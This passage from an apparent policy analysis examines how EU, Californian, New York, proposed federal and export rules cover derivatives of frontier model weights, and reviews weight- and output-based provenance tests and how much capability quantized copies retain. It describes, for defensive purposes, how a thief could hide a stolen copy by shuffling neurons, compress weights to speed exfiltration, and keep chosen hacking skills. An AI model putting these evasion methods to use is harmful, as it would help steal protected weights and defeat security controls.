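This rule assigns legal duties and was not designed to prevent theft. A company that receives the weights under licence and fine-tunes them lightly doesn't become the provider of the modified model, even if that model is more dangerous than the original. If a customer fine-tunes through an API, it may be unclear who modified the model. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

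### Which computation a student inherits

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Whether a student crosses this line depends on what counts as its training. The European Commission gives three relevant rules:

- **Existing weights:** if a model starts from existing weights or merges them, the computation that trained those weights counts.
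- **Synthetic data:** if a model trains on AI-generated data that isn't public, the computation that generated the data counts. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps 10, all 100 count.
- **The teacher's own training:** the computation that trained a distillation teacher doesn't count.

Suppose the 20-billion-weight student starts from random weights and trains on 10 trillion tokens, all generated by the original model and never published. Its own training takes 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is far below the threshold.

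But the teacher also used computation to generate the data. Generating a token takes about a third of the computation of training on one, so the teacher used about 2 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁵ operations. This brings the total to 2.12 × 10²⁵, which puts the student over the threshold. If the developer had published the same data first, the teacher's computation would not count and the student would stay below the threshold.

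The starting weights matter even more. If the developer builds the student by removing layers from the original and retraining the rest, the original's 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations count toward the student's total. Two students of the same size and skill could therefore have very different totals.

The guidelines don't settle whether an in-house student is a new model or part of its teacher. The Commission mentions distillation when it explains its broad definition of a model. It also excludes the teacher's training computation "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so it seems to allow for both. A student that starts from random weights could count as later development of the original or as a new model that begins with its own pretraining run.

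If the student is a new model above 10²⁵ operations, its developer can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by using benchmark results and forecasts to show that its capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason. Because the test is again based on capability, a student that is weak but easy to improve might leave the systemic-risk category.

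The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter also have doubts about the threshold. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years and recommend that the Commission explore measures based on capability.

### Using changes in behaviour

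The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has proposed judging whether a modified model is new by how much its behaviour has changed. This can produce a different result from the one-third rule, because a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour a lot.

The fine-tuning in the earlier example used 0.005% of the original's computation, but the resulting model might answer thousands of dangerous questions that the original refused. A behavioural comparison could detect this if testers included those questions. A company could also use a great deal of computation on further training that hardly changes the model's answers.

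Calling a derivative "new" could either strengthen or weaken the security of its weights. It might then need its own risk assessment, which could find a danger that the company had missed, but the developer might also argue that the original's controls no longer apply. The unlearned copy might count as new under a behavioural test because it behaves very differently on questions about weapons, even though someone may still be able to restore what it lost. A rule that uses behaviour to trigger new tests would need a second rule to keep the original's controls in place until the tests are complete.

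### California's derivative clause

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, dealt with derivatives more directly than the EU texts. It applied to a "covered model", which meant one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also defined a "covered model derivative" as any of the following:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications other than fine-tuning
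- a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations
- a copy combined with other software

Under California's fixed limit, fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, produced a covered model in its own right. That limit is close to the EU's 4 × 10²⁵ for the hypothetical original model, but the EU's limit grows with the original's training compute.

The bill required developers to protect the covered model and any derivatives they controlled against unauthorized access. Rounding the weights is a post-training modification, so the 4-bit copy would have needed protection regardless of its score. The unlearned copy would have qualified as a fine-tuned copy. The bill's approach is close to the shared-parameters test.

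The definition depended on the word "copy". A student model trained from random weights isn't a copy of its teacher, even if it reproduces most of what the teacher can do. It would have been covered only if its own training used enough computation and money to make it a covered model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his reasons was that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. A small but capable model distilled from a larger one is a good example of what he thought the bill could miss.

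But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and dropped the definition of a derivative. It is mainly a transparency law, which requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights. It counts both the original training and later fine-tuning towards the threshold, so fine-tuning a frontier model doesn't reset its count. It doesn't specify how to treat compressed models or smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs.

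### New York's distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act came closer to covering distilled models. Under the text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, a model counted as a "frontier model" if it took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, or if it was distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million.

The clause covered smaller models trained on a larger model or its outputs, as long as they had "similar or equivalent capabilities". The two models didn't have to share weights. The clause therefore combined lineage with something like the equal-capability test. It would not have covered a weak student model, even if someone could easily improve it.

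The cost condition could also have excluded a strong student. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training the hypothetical student would cost about $1.7 million, and generating its training data with the teacher would cost about $28 million. Whether the student counted would depend on whether the law included the cost of the data.

An amendment in March 2026 removed the distillation clause and brought New York's definitions close to California's. When Hochul signed the act, she said the agreed changes were meant to build on California's framework and create a shared standard for the two states. A shared standard saves companies from having to classify the same model twice, but California could equally have created one by adopting New York's clause. Hochul's reason therefore doesn't show that distilled models are harmless.

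### The proposed federal FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, proposed by U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte, would set national rules for frontier models. The text, dated July 22, 2026, still has blanks for the bill number and committee. As a proposal, it places no duties on developers.

The bill defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. Large developers would have to explain how they protect "nonpublic model weights". The bill defines a model weight as a parameter in a frontier model that training has adjusted and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

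A quantized copy probably qualifies as a frontier model. Its weights clearly affect its outputs, and the values of those weights come from a training run above the threshold. A developer could object that a rounding program produced the final numbers after training had ended. But accepting that objection would let a company or a thief remove legal protection from a frontier model in a few hours while keeping nearly all its abilities. It would also affect how the company treated the theft of a quantized copy, because the bill counts unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident.

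The student probably doesn't qualify. The bill also counts fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model, but this student has its own training run, whose 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations are about 1% of the threshold. Even if regulators added the computation that produced its training data, as the EU does, the total would be 2.12 × 10²⁵, still below the threshold. The case for including the original's count would be much stronger if the student were made from the original's own layers.

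The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the threshold at least every two years. But the House text only allows increases, so the official couldn't lower the threshold to include small student models if they became dangerous. The official would also write criteria for a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights. Compressing a model for internal research wouldn't easily fit that definition.

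### The rescinded export rule

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued an export rule known as the AI Diffusion Framework. It would have required licences to send the weights of certain closed models abroad, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

The rule did not control published weights. If someone fine-tuned an open-weight model and kept the result private, that version also stayed uncontrolled as long as the fine-tuning was light. More substantial training could make it a controlled model.

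This makes sense for exports, because a foreign buyer could download the same base model and do the light fine-tuning itself. The EU's exemption relies on a similar idea, but it is based on a comparison of capabilities, whereas the export rule depended on where the weights came from and how much training someone had added. The EU's code can therefore exempt a closed student model that shares nothing with any public model.

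### Which of the eight copies each text covers

The table shows how these texts apply to the hypothetical original and its eight copies. In this example, the original took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, its weights are private, and its developer is large enough for each law to apply. The early checkpoint comes a tenth of the way through training, after 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Both students start from random weights and are weaker than the best public model.

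"Yes" means the developer's duties or export restrictions would extend to the copy. For the EU guidelines, it means the copy is part of the same model. An asterisk marks an interpretation where the wording doesn't settle the matter.

| Copy | EU code | EU guidelines | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act, December 2025 | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and FRONTIER Act | Export rule (rescinded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
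| 1. Renamed twin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. 4-bit copy | Yes* | Yes | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* |
| 3. Helpful-only version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Yes | Yes* |
| 4. Unlearned copy | Depends on the meaning of "inferior"* | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Yes | Yes* |
| 5. Bare adapter | Yes* | Yes* | Unclear* | Unclear* | Unclear* | Unclear* |
| 6. In-house student | No, unless "capabilities" includes cheap improvements* | Unclear* | No* | No, unless its capabilities are similar and its compute cost exceeds $5 million | No* | No* |
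| 7. Outsiders' student | No* | No* | No* | Not the original developer's duty* | No* | No* |
| 8. Early checkpoint | No, if weaker than a public model | Yes | Yes, because protection had to start before training* | No* | No* | No* |

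## Can shared parameters decide whether a copy is covered?

Like California's vetoed bill, a shared-parameters test depends on where a file's parameters came from rather than what the model can do. The developer still has to decide how much those parameters can change before the file is no longer covered.

### Identical files, similar weights and shared descent

The strictest version covers only exact duplicates. A developer can find these with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Identical files always give the same code, but changing one bit of a 2-terabyte file gives a completely different one. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, rule out hashes as evidence of ancestry because any change to the weights changes the hash. A hash would identify only one of the eight hypothetical copies, the renamed twin.

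A looser version covers a copy whose weights are close to the original's. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers and compares the directions of the two lists. It is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Rounding the weights barely changes it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.998 between a roughly 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, a public model, and the full-precision version, and 0.003 between the same copy and an unrelated model of the same shape.

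The cut-off is hard to set. On Thakur and Khoury's own similarity score, which also has a maximum of 1, the chat version of Meta's public model Llama 2 scored 0.995 against its base. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 much further, scored 0.336. A cut-off of 0.9 would exclude CodeLlama, although its weights came from Llama 2. A team could also get a protected model out from under the rule by training it for longer.

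The loosest shared-parameter test covers any model that has a common ancestor with the original, however much the weights have changed. Thakur and Khoury call two models related if they inherit weights from a common ancestor through steps such as fine-tuning, pruning, quantization or merging an adapter. Under this definition, a student model that starts from random weights is unrelated to its teacher, even if it imitates the teacher perfectly.

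### Testing whether two models had separate starts

A developer can usually show from its own training records that a copy descends from a particular model. If the records are missing or someone disputes them, the weights also contain evidence of descent.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models began from independent random weights. Their null hypothesis, the assumption the test tries to reject, is that the models did. They treat only the starting weights as random, so two models with separate starts count as independent even if they trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

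The method uses the fact that the neurons in a layer have no natural order. If someone swaps neurons 5 and 9, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the model computes exactly the same thing. The random start favours no position, and the usual training methods treat all positions alike. Training was therefore as likely to produce any shuffled version of the finished model as the version it did produce. Statisticians call such versions exchangeable. The test has three steps:

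1. Measure how similar model A's weights are to model B's, position by position.
2. Shuffle A's neurons at random and measure again, for example 99 times.
3. Rank the real A among all 100 versions.

If A and B had independent starts, the real A is no more likely than any shuffled version to resemble B most closely, so it comes first with a probability of 1 in 100. This is the p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if the null hypothesis of independent starts is true. It is exact because it follows from the symmetry, without estimating how similar unrelated models usually are. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, neuron 5 in B still resembles neuron 5 in A, and shuffling A's neurons destroys the match.

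With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also use a faster method, which pairs each neuron in A with a similar one in B and checks whether the pairs are in the same order. If a layer had only ten neurons, the pairs from two unrelated models would be in exactly the same order once in 3,628,800 tries. The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 has 11,008 neurons in each of 32 such layers, and the test combines the evidence from all of them.

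Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 open-weight models with that architecture, or 210 pairs. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs, many with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, or 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. That is above the EU's one-third threshold for modified models, but the weights still clearly showed that Llemma came from Llama 2.

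Similar training did not make two independently trained models look related. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights and data orders. They compared the pair at four points in training, using four tests each time. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many comparisons.

### Reordered neurons and changed architectures

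Someone who wants to hide a copy can shuffle its neurons after fine-tuning. The model works as before, but its parameters are no longer in the same positions as the original's. When Thakur and Khoury did this to fine-tuned versions of four public models, cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that still works after someone shuffles a model's neurons. In many language models, each of these neurons multiplies two values that come from separate weight matrices. Anyone who reorders the neurons must reorder both matrices in the same way, or the model breaks. The test therefore matches the two models' neurons twice, once using each set of values, and checks whether the matchings agree. It also works on models with different numbers of neurons or layers.

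The second test doesn't give an exact p-value, because the symmetry argument no longer applies, but its results behave like p-values in practice. They were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 across 141 unrelated pairs, and were close to 0 for every related pair.

Zhu and colleagues also took a fine-tuned Llama 2 and replaced blocks of neurons, one at a time, with new blocks trained from random weights to imitate the old ones. The test still detected a relationship in every replaced block. It can therefore detect very close imitation inside a model even when the imitating block has no copied weights, but this doesn't show that it would recognise a whole student model.

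Thakur and Khoury deal with shuffling through algebra. For each layer, they multiply the matrix of outgoing weights by the matrix of incoming weights:

M = W_out × W_in

Each entry of M is a sum over all the neurons, so their order makes no difference. Trained models tend to share one feature of M, a component along the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). Thakur and Khoury subtract it, because it would make unrelated models look alike:

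R = M − (t / d) × I

Here, t is the sum of M's diagonal entries and d is the number of rows. The final score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' R matrices after matching their layers. The method requires both models to have the same depth and width.

This score must be compared with scores for models known to be unrelated. With n independent comparison models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). Thakur and Khoury had seven for Llama 2, so their lowest possible p-value was 1/8. A frontier developer might find no outside models of the same shape. Zhu and colleagues' first test doesn't need them, because it creates its own comparisons by shuffling.

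### Scores for each kind of derivative

Thakur and Khoury also measured how different kinds of derivative score against their originals. They used small language models with about 30 million weights.

| Model compared with the original | Pairs | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Adapter merged into the model | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
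| Pruned by 30–70% | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled student | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

The students scored no higher than the independent models. The samples are small, but the gap between the two groups is very large.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested their tool on public models whose makers had documented the parent models. It identified the right parent for all 13 models in the main test and made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. It needs only 100 to 300 MB of a model of about 15 GB.

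The tool can't yet align models of different depths, so it wrongly reported no match for SOLAR-10.7B, a 32-layer model extended to 48 layers. It also labelled one lightly fine-tuned model as a quantized copy, because the weights had hardly moved. That mistake wouldn't affect a rule based on descent, which covers both fine-tuned and quantized copies.

A determined thief could do more than shuffle neurons. In one of Thakur and Khoury's experiments on small networks, an attacker lowered the score to the threshold for unrelated models while losing 1.5% in performance. Getting reliably below the threshold meant losing 12%. Such attacks matter less when a developer is honestly classifying its own files than when it is trying to identify a leaked one.

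### Comparing outputs alone

*Who Built This Model?*, a 2026 paper on tracing model lineage, groups provenance methods by the access they need. Some read the stored weights, some run the model and examine its internal activity, and others use only its answers. Only the last kind can be used when a suspect model runs on someone else's servers.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether a suspect model derives from a possible parent by sending both the same random prompts and counting how often they choose the same next token. They then compare the suspect in the same way with control models known not to be its parents. The suspect counts as a derivative only if it agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control.

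Suppose the suspect model agrees with the original on 1,800 of 3,000 prompts (60%) and with the closest control on 1,500 (50%). The gap is about 7.8 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference), so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

Nikolić and colleagues tried to identify models' unknown parents on two benchmarks containing over 600 models, none with more than 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, they report precision (the share of claimed matches that are real) of 90–95% and recall (the share of real derivatives found) of 80–90%. When they already suspected a particular parent, precision was close to 100% and recall stayed about the same. This second case is closer to a developer's situation, because a developer knows which original it wants to protect, but the test would still miss at least one derivative in ten.

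Using more prompts doesn't solve this. A gap of 51% to 50% would be less than one standard error with 3,000 prompts but about 4.5 standard errors with 100,000. The result would then count as a match, even though similar training data could explain such a small difference. On the benchmark of smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%.

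In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for mistakes that models share. They select 40 multiple-choice questions on which the source model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, even when the options change order, and on which an unrelated model rarely chooses it. A suspect model that repeats these mistakes is probably related to the source.

The test of Stemma covered 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, including 98 related pairs. With false alarms limited to 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 86 of the 98. The benchmark included unrelated models that are likely to look alike, taken from three groups of Alibaba's Qwen models with similar designs and training recipes but separate origins. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B matched 39 of its parent's 40 answers, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched 10, about what random guessing would produce.

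Zhang and colleagues break down these results by type of source model, not by type of derivative. Stemma found 91.8% of the relatives of pretrained models and 85.7% of the relatives of models trained to follow instructions. The benchmark contains quantized and distilled variants, but its distilled models started with the weights of their group's base model and were then trained on text from another model, so detecting them is not evidence that Stemma can detect a distilled model that started with random weights.

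The results of output tests also depend on how testers format the prompts. Zhang and colleagues retested the method of Nikolić and colleagues with one prompt format for every model, and it ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 98.8% of the time. When each model used its recommended format, this fell to 55.6%, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found in *TokenPrint* that independent models trained on identical data had more similar outputs than fine-tuned models with a shared base, scoring 0.48 against 0.39 on their similarity measure. Correcting for vocabulary brought the scores to 0.35 and 0.33 but didn't reverse their order. A rule based on this score would rate unrelated models as more alike than real relatives. The 4-bit copies scored 0.82 to 0.85 against their originals, only just above the highest score between different models, 0.81.

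### Which of the eight copies the test covers

The table applies the three versions of the test to the hypothetical trillion-weight original. Both students start from random weights.

| Copy | Identical file | Close weights | Shared descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Renamed twin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. 4-bit copy | No | Yes, once decoded | Yes |
| 3. Helpful-only version | No | Probably | Yes |
| 4. Unlearned copy | No | Probably | Yes |
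| 5. Bare adapter | No | No | Unclear |
| 6. In-house student | No | No | No |
| 7. Outsiders' student | No | No | No |
| 8. Early checkpoint | No | Probably not | Yes, if ancestors count |

The unlearned copy stays under the original's controls, even if nobody could ever restore the hazardous knowledge, because its weights come from the original.

The finished original descends from the early checkpoint, so a rule that covers only descendants would leave the checkpoint out. To cover it, the rule has to include ancestors too. Taken literally, a rule that includes ancestors would protect even the random parameters from before the first training step, which can't do anything. The developer could start coverage at a later checkpoint, but choosing one sensibly means considering what the model could do by then.

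The adapter is difficult to classify because it contains none of the original's weights. Its two thin matrices have different shapes from the matrix they modify, so a weight comparison has nothing to match. Once someone merges the adapter into the original, the result is clearly a relative, with merged adapters scoring at least 0.996. The rule would then cover the adapter's 3.2 billion numbers only after they are merged.

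A developer could instead cover every file made using the original's weights. That would include the adapter, but also every output the original has produced and the in-house student, since the team ran the original to generate the student's training data. A narrower rule would cover files designed to be added to the original's weights. This would include the adapter and leave out the students, and training records would usually be enough to apply it.

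### A student built from some of the original's layers

Developers often build a smaller model from parts of a larger one. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B and training the result further. Zhu and colleagues' second test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers had supplied the smaller model's 28. It also indicated that Meta had kept 8,192 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer, and that the kept neurons were spread across the layer.

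Partial descent is therefore detectable, but the developer still has to decide how much is enough for a copy to be covered. Suppose the trillion-weight original has 100 layers of 10 billion weights each, and a 20-billion-weight student starts from two of them. Those layers hold 2% of the original's weights but make up 100% of the student's starting weights. A 10% minimum would exclude the student if the share is measured against the original, and include it if the share is measured against the student.

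Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model, if they have a list of possible parents. For a public model called Monarch-7B, they estimated shares of 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, close to the 36%, 34% and 30% its maker had published. But even an accurate estimate doesn't show what share makes a model dangerous.

The simplest rule is to cover any model that inherits at least one layer from the original. This is easy to apply and avoids arguments about percentages, but it would put strict controls on a harmless text classifier that reused one layer. It would also treat two equally capable student models differently if one started from the original's layers and the other from random weights.

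### A protected model built on a public one

Some private models start from weights that anyone can download. Zhu and colleagues tested the Mistral model that leaked in January 2024 and found that it was not independent of Llama 2 70B. Meta had already published Llama 2, so only Mistral's changes to the weights were secret.

If a rule covers everything that shares descent with such a model, it also covers the public base and every public model made from it. The tests can't correct this, because they don't distinguish a model's child from its sibling. The developer has to subtract the public base and compare only the changes. Three weights are enough to show the idea:

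| Model | Weights | Change from the public base |
|---|---|---|
| Public base | 1.00, 2.00, 3.00 | None |
| Protected model | 1.02, 1.99, 3.01 | +0.02, −0.01, +0.01 |
| Another company's fine-tuned model | 1.01, 2.02, 3.00 | +0.01, +0.02, 0 |
| Altered copy of the protected model | 1.02, 1.99, 3.02 | +0.02, −0.01, +0.02 |

The full sets of weights all have cosine similarities above 0.999, so comparing them doesn't help tell the models apart. Comparing only the changes gives the altered copy a score of 0.95 against the protected model and the other company's model a score of 0. Bin Adil and Aamir use the same subtraction to analyse merged models, because the changes from separate training runs usually point in nearly unrelated directions. The subtraction worked on Monarch-7B even though the merging method had added noise about as large as the changes.

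A public base also makes the adapter far more important, because a thief can download the base and the adapter holds everything that was secret. In the earlier example, a thief could get the adapter out in 23 days, compared with 20 years for the full model. A rule based only on matching the base's weights would cover 2 TB of public data but not the adapter, which is the one file that needs protection. For these models, the rule should cover the private changes in any form, whether in an adapter or merged into a full set of weights.

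### Ancestry and danger

The main advantage of a descent rule is that a developer can apply it as soon as a file exists, without waiting for hazard evaluations. Better testing methods won't change the result later. Coverage also doesn't lapse when someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, as it can under the EU code. The training system logs which weights a job loaded and which file it saved, so two people with the same records should reach the same answer.

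Outsiders without those records can disagree much more easily. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over the number for days before anyone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma's scores as the only basis for enforcement.

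The main objection is that a model's ancestry doesn't reliably show whether it is dangerous. A model can still show signs of descent after losing most of its weights. In another of Thakur and Khoury's experiments, small networks still scored at least 0.58 after pruning removed 85% of their weights. In the earlier count of people with access, a descent rule puts the 50 testers with the unlearned copy and the 30 engineers with the early checkpoint under the strictest controls. If those files are harmless, the controls slow down 80 people for no benefit.

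The rule's omissions are more serious. An in-house student trained from random starting weights may keep much of the original's hazardous capability and still fall outside the rule. Teams could therefore avoid the controls by distilling the original into such a model and storing it on an ordinary server. Loosening the definition of descent wouldn't help, because the student inherits no weights. Shared descent can be a reason to protect a file, but a file without it may still need protection.

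## How much capability survives each kind of derivation?

A shared-parameters test can protect harmless copies or miss dangerous ones. How often it does so depends on how much of the original's capability each kind of copy keeps. One way to express this is retention, the copy's score divided by the original's. If the original solves 50 tasks and a copy solves 45, retention is 90%. Retention describes a copy before anyone trains it further.

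### How rounding error grows as bits are removed

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, give the basic formula for rounding a block of weights to b bits:

code = round((w − min) / s), where s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

Here w is a weight, min and max are the smallest and largest weights in its block, and s is the gap between neighbouring values. To use the weight, the software computes min + code × s. Suppose a block runs from −0.75 to 0.75 and one of its weights is 0.41. At 4 bits, s is 1.5 / 15 = 0.1. The weight is 11.6 gaps above the minimum, which rounds to a code of 12, so the software reads it back as 0.45.

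| Bits | Possible values | Gap | 0.41 becomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.006 | 0.409 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Each bit removed roughly doubles the gap between the values a weight can take. A model can tolerate an error of 10% in a single weight because each neuron adds up thousands of weighted inputs, and many of the errors cancel out. Better methods also correct for the rounding errors. GPTQ, for example, runs sample text through the model and adjusts the weights to compensate.

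### Knowledge questions and long reasoning

Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. The paper's averages cover three mathematics tests, one graduate-level science test and one programming test. The table gives the reasoning models' best result at each precision.

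| Model and test | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, knowledge questions | 87.4 | 87.5 | 87.2 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B, short coding problems | 86.8 | 87.0 | 85.1 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge questions | 68.3 | 68.0 | 66.9 | Not tested |
| 32-billion-weight reasoning model, average | 74.5 | 75.1 | 73.7 | 71.3 |
| 7-billion-weight reasoning model, average | 63.3 | 64.2 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
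| 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model, average | 48.7 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 38.1 |

Quantizing a model to 4 bits barely lowers its scores on these tests. At 3 bits, the smallest reasoning model loses more than a fifth of its score, while the largest loses about 4%.

But *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) found larger losses on reasoning. After quantization with two standard 4-bit methods, Llama 3.1 8B kept more than 99% of its performance on knowledge questions but only 87% and 81% of its reasoning performance, averaged over three tests. With an 8-bit method, it kept 88% of its reasoning performance on the same tests.

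Quantization lowers accuracy more on harder problems. With one common 3-bit method, the 7-billion-weight model fell only from 91% to 89% on primary-school arithmetic, but from 45% to 30% on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. One likely reason is that small errors build up over a long solution. If the original gets each step right 98% of the time and the copy 95%, the copy retains 97% of the original's accuracy on a one-step problem. On a problem with 20 steps that must all be right, the original succeeds 67% of the time and the copy 36%, so retention falls to 54%.

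These results suggest that a frontier model would lose less, because it is far larger. But frontier models also get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In Liu and colleagues' tests at 3 bits, a model trained this way lost 15 points on the competition problems, compared with 10 for a model of the same size trained on another model's answers. Comparing two models can't establish that the training method caused the difference.

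A quantized model can score lower even when it is still able to find the right answer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that in up to 52% of failures, the quantized model reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

### Long agent tasks

Agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps, are closer than exam questions to the attacks in OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) tests a compressed copy of Qwen3.8-27B, a public model with 27 billion weights, on two sets of agent tasks. The software engineering tasks average about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes each.

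| Bits per weight | File size | Software tasks solved, of 113 | Command-line score | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.6 GB, including image processing | 44 | 62.6 | 97.7 |
| 3.0 | 10.1 GB | 47 | 63.8 | 98.3 |
| 2.5 | 8.4 GB | 46 | 60.2 | 96.5 |
| 2.0 | 6.8 GB | 33 | 52.4 | 86.0 |

The 3-bit copy's lead over the original could be due to chance, since each model attempted each software task only once. The drop at 2 bits is clearer.

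Other people's compressed copies of the same model did much worse. Kim cites results from the software company Unsloth, in which a copy at about 4.2 bits solved 90% as many software tasks as the original, a 3-bit copy 63% as many, and a 2.9-bit copy only 24% as many. Yet the 3-bit copy had scored within a point of the original on competition maths. Unsloth used different agent software, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but the spread within Unsloth's results shows that the number of bits doesn't determine how much capability a copy keeps.

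Kim's method tunes the compressed model on text that the original wrote while working as an agent. An early 2-bit copy tuned only on coding sessions scored 77.3% on competition maths, and adding maths, science and other general material raised the score to 86.0%. Someone who compresses a model can therefore influence which skills survive. A thief who wanted only the original's hacking skills could accept large losses elsewhere.

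If Kim's result holds for frontier models, it also weakens limits on outbound data. At 2.5 bits, the hypothetical trillion-weight original would be about 0.31 TB. Under the limit of 100 GB a year, an attacker would need about three years to take it, compared with five for the 4-bit copy. RAND's more cautious advice, to treat the effective size as a tenth of the size in memory, still leaves some margin. But Kim tested his own method on a single model, which is too little evidence for setting a security limit.

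Final scores can also hide damage. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as customer service agents. Reducing Google's Gemma-4-31B to 4 bits barely changed its score on telecoms tasks, which fell from 66.7% to 65.4%. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends a task, which gave the model time to recover. Counting only successes with at most two failed calls widened the gap between the two versions from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

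Jang and colleagues found a significant rise in errors in only two of ten model-task combinations. But in hazard evaluations, the number of mistakes allowed could matter a lot. A failed command on a real network might alert defenders, so a copy that matches the original in a test that allows many mistakes could be a less effective attacker.

Smaller studies also give mixed results. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that 4-bit coding agents can keep their final accuracy but fail in different ways. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026), neither 8-bit nor 4-bit agents were consistently better at recovering when a tool failed. Depending on the prompt, one model's results ranged from 50 points better at 4 bits to 35 points better at 8 bits. One of the models in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) performed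 about equally well from 8 down to 3 bits.

### The missing hazard comparison

There appears to be no published study comparing a quantized model with its original on the same hazard evaluations. Developers may have made such comparisons privately.

The closest published evidence is *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), which reports that simple 8-bit rounding lowered the scores of two small specialist models by less than 1%. At 4 bits, the larger model lost around 4 points and the smaller lost 2.78%. The rounding used no sample text to correct for errors, so a better method would probably have lost less. The tests measured what the models knew about security, not whether they could break into a system.

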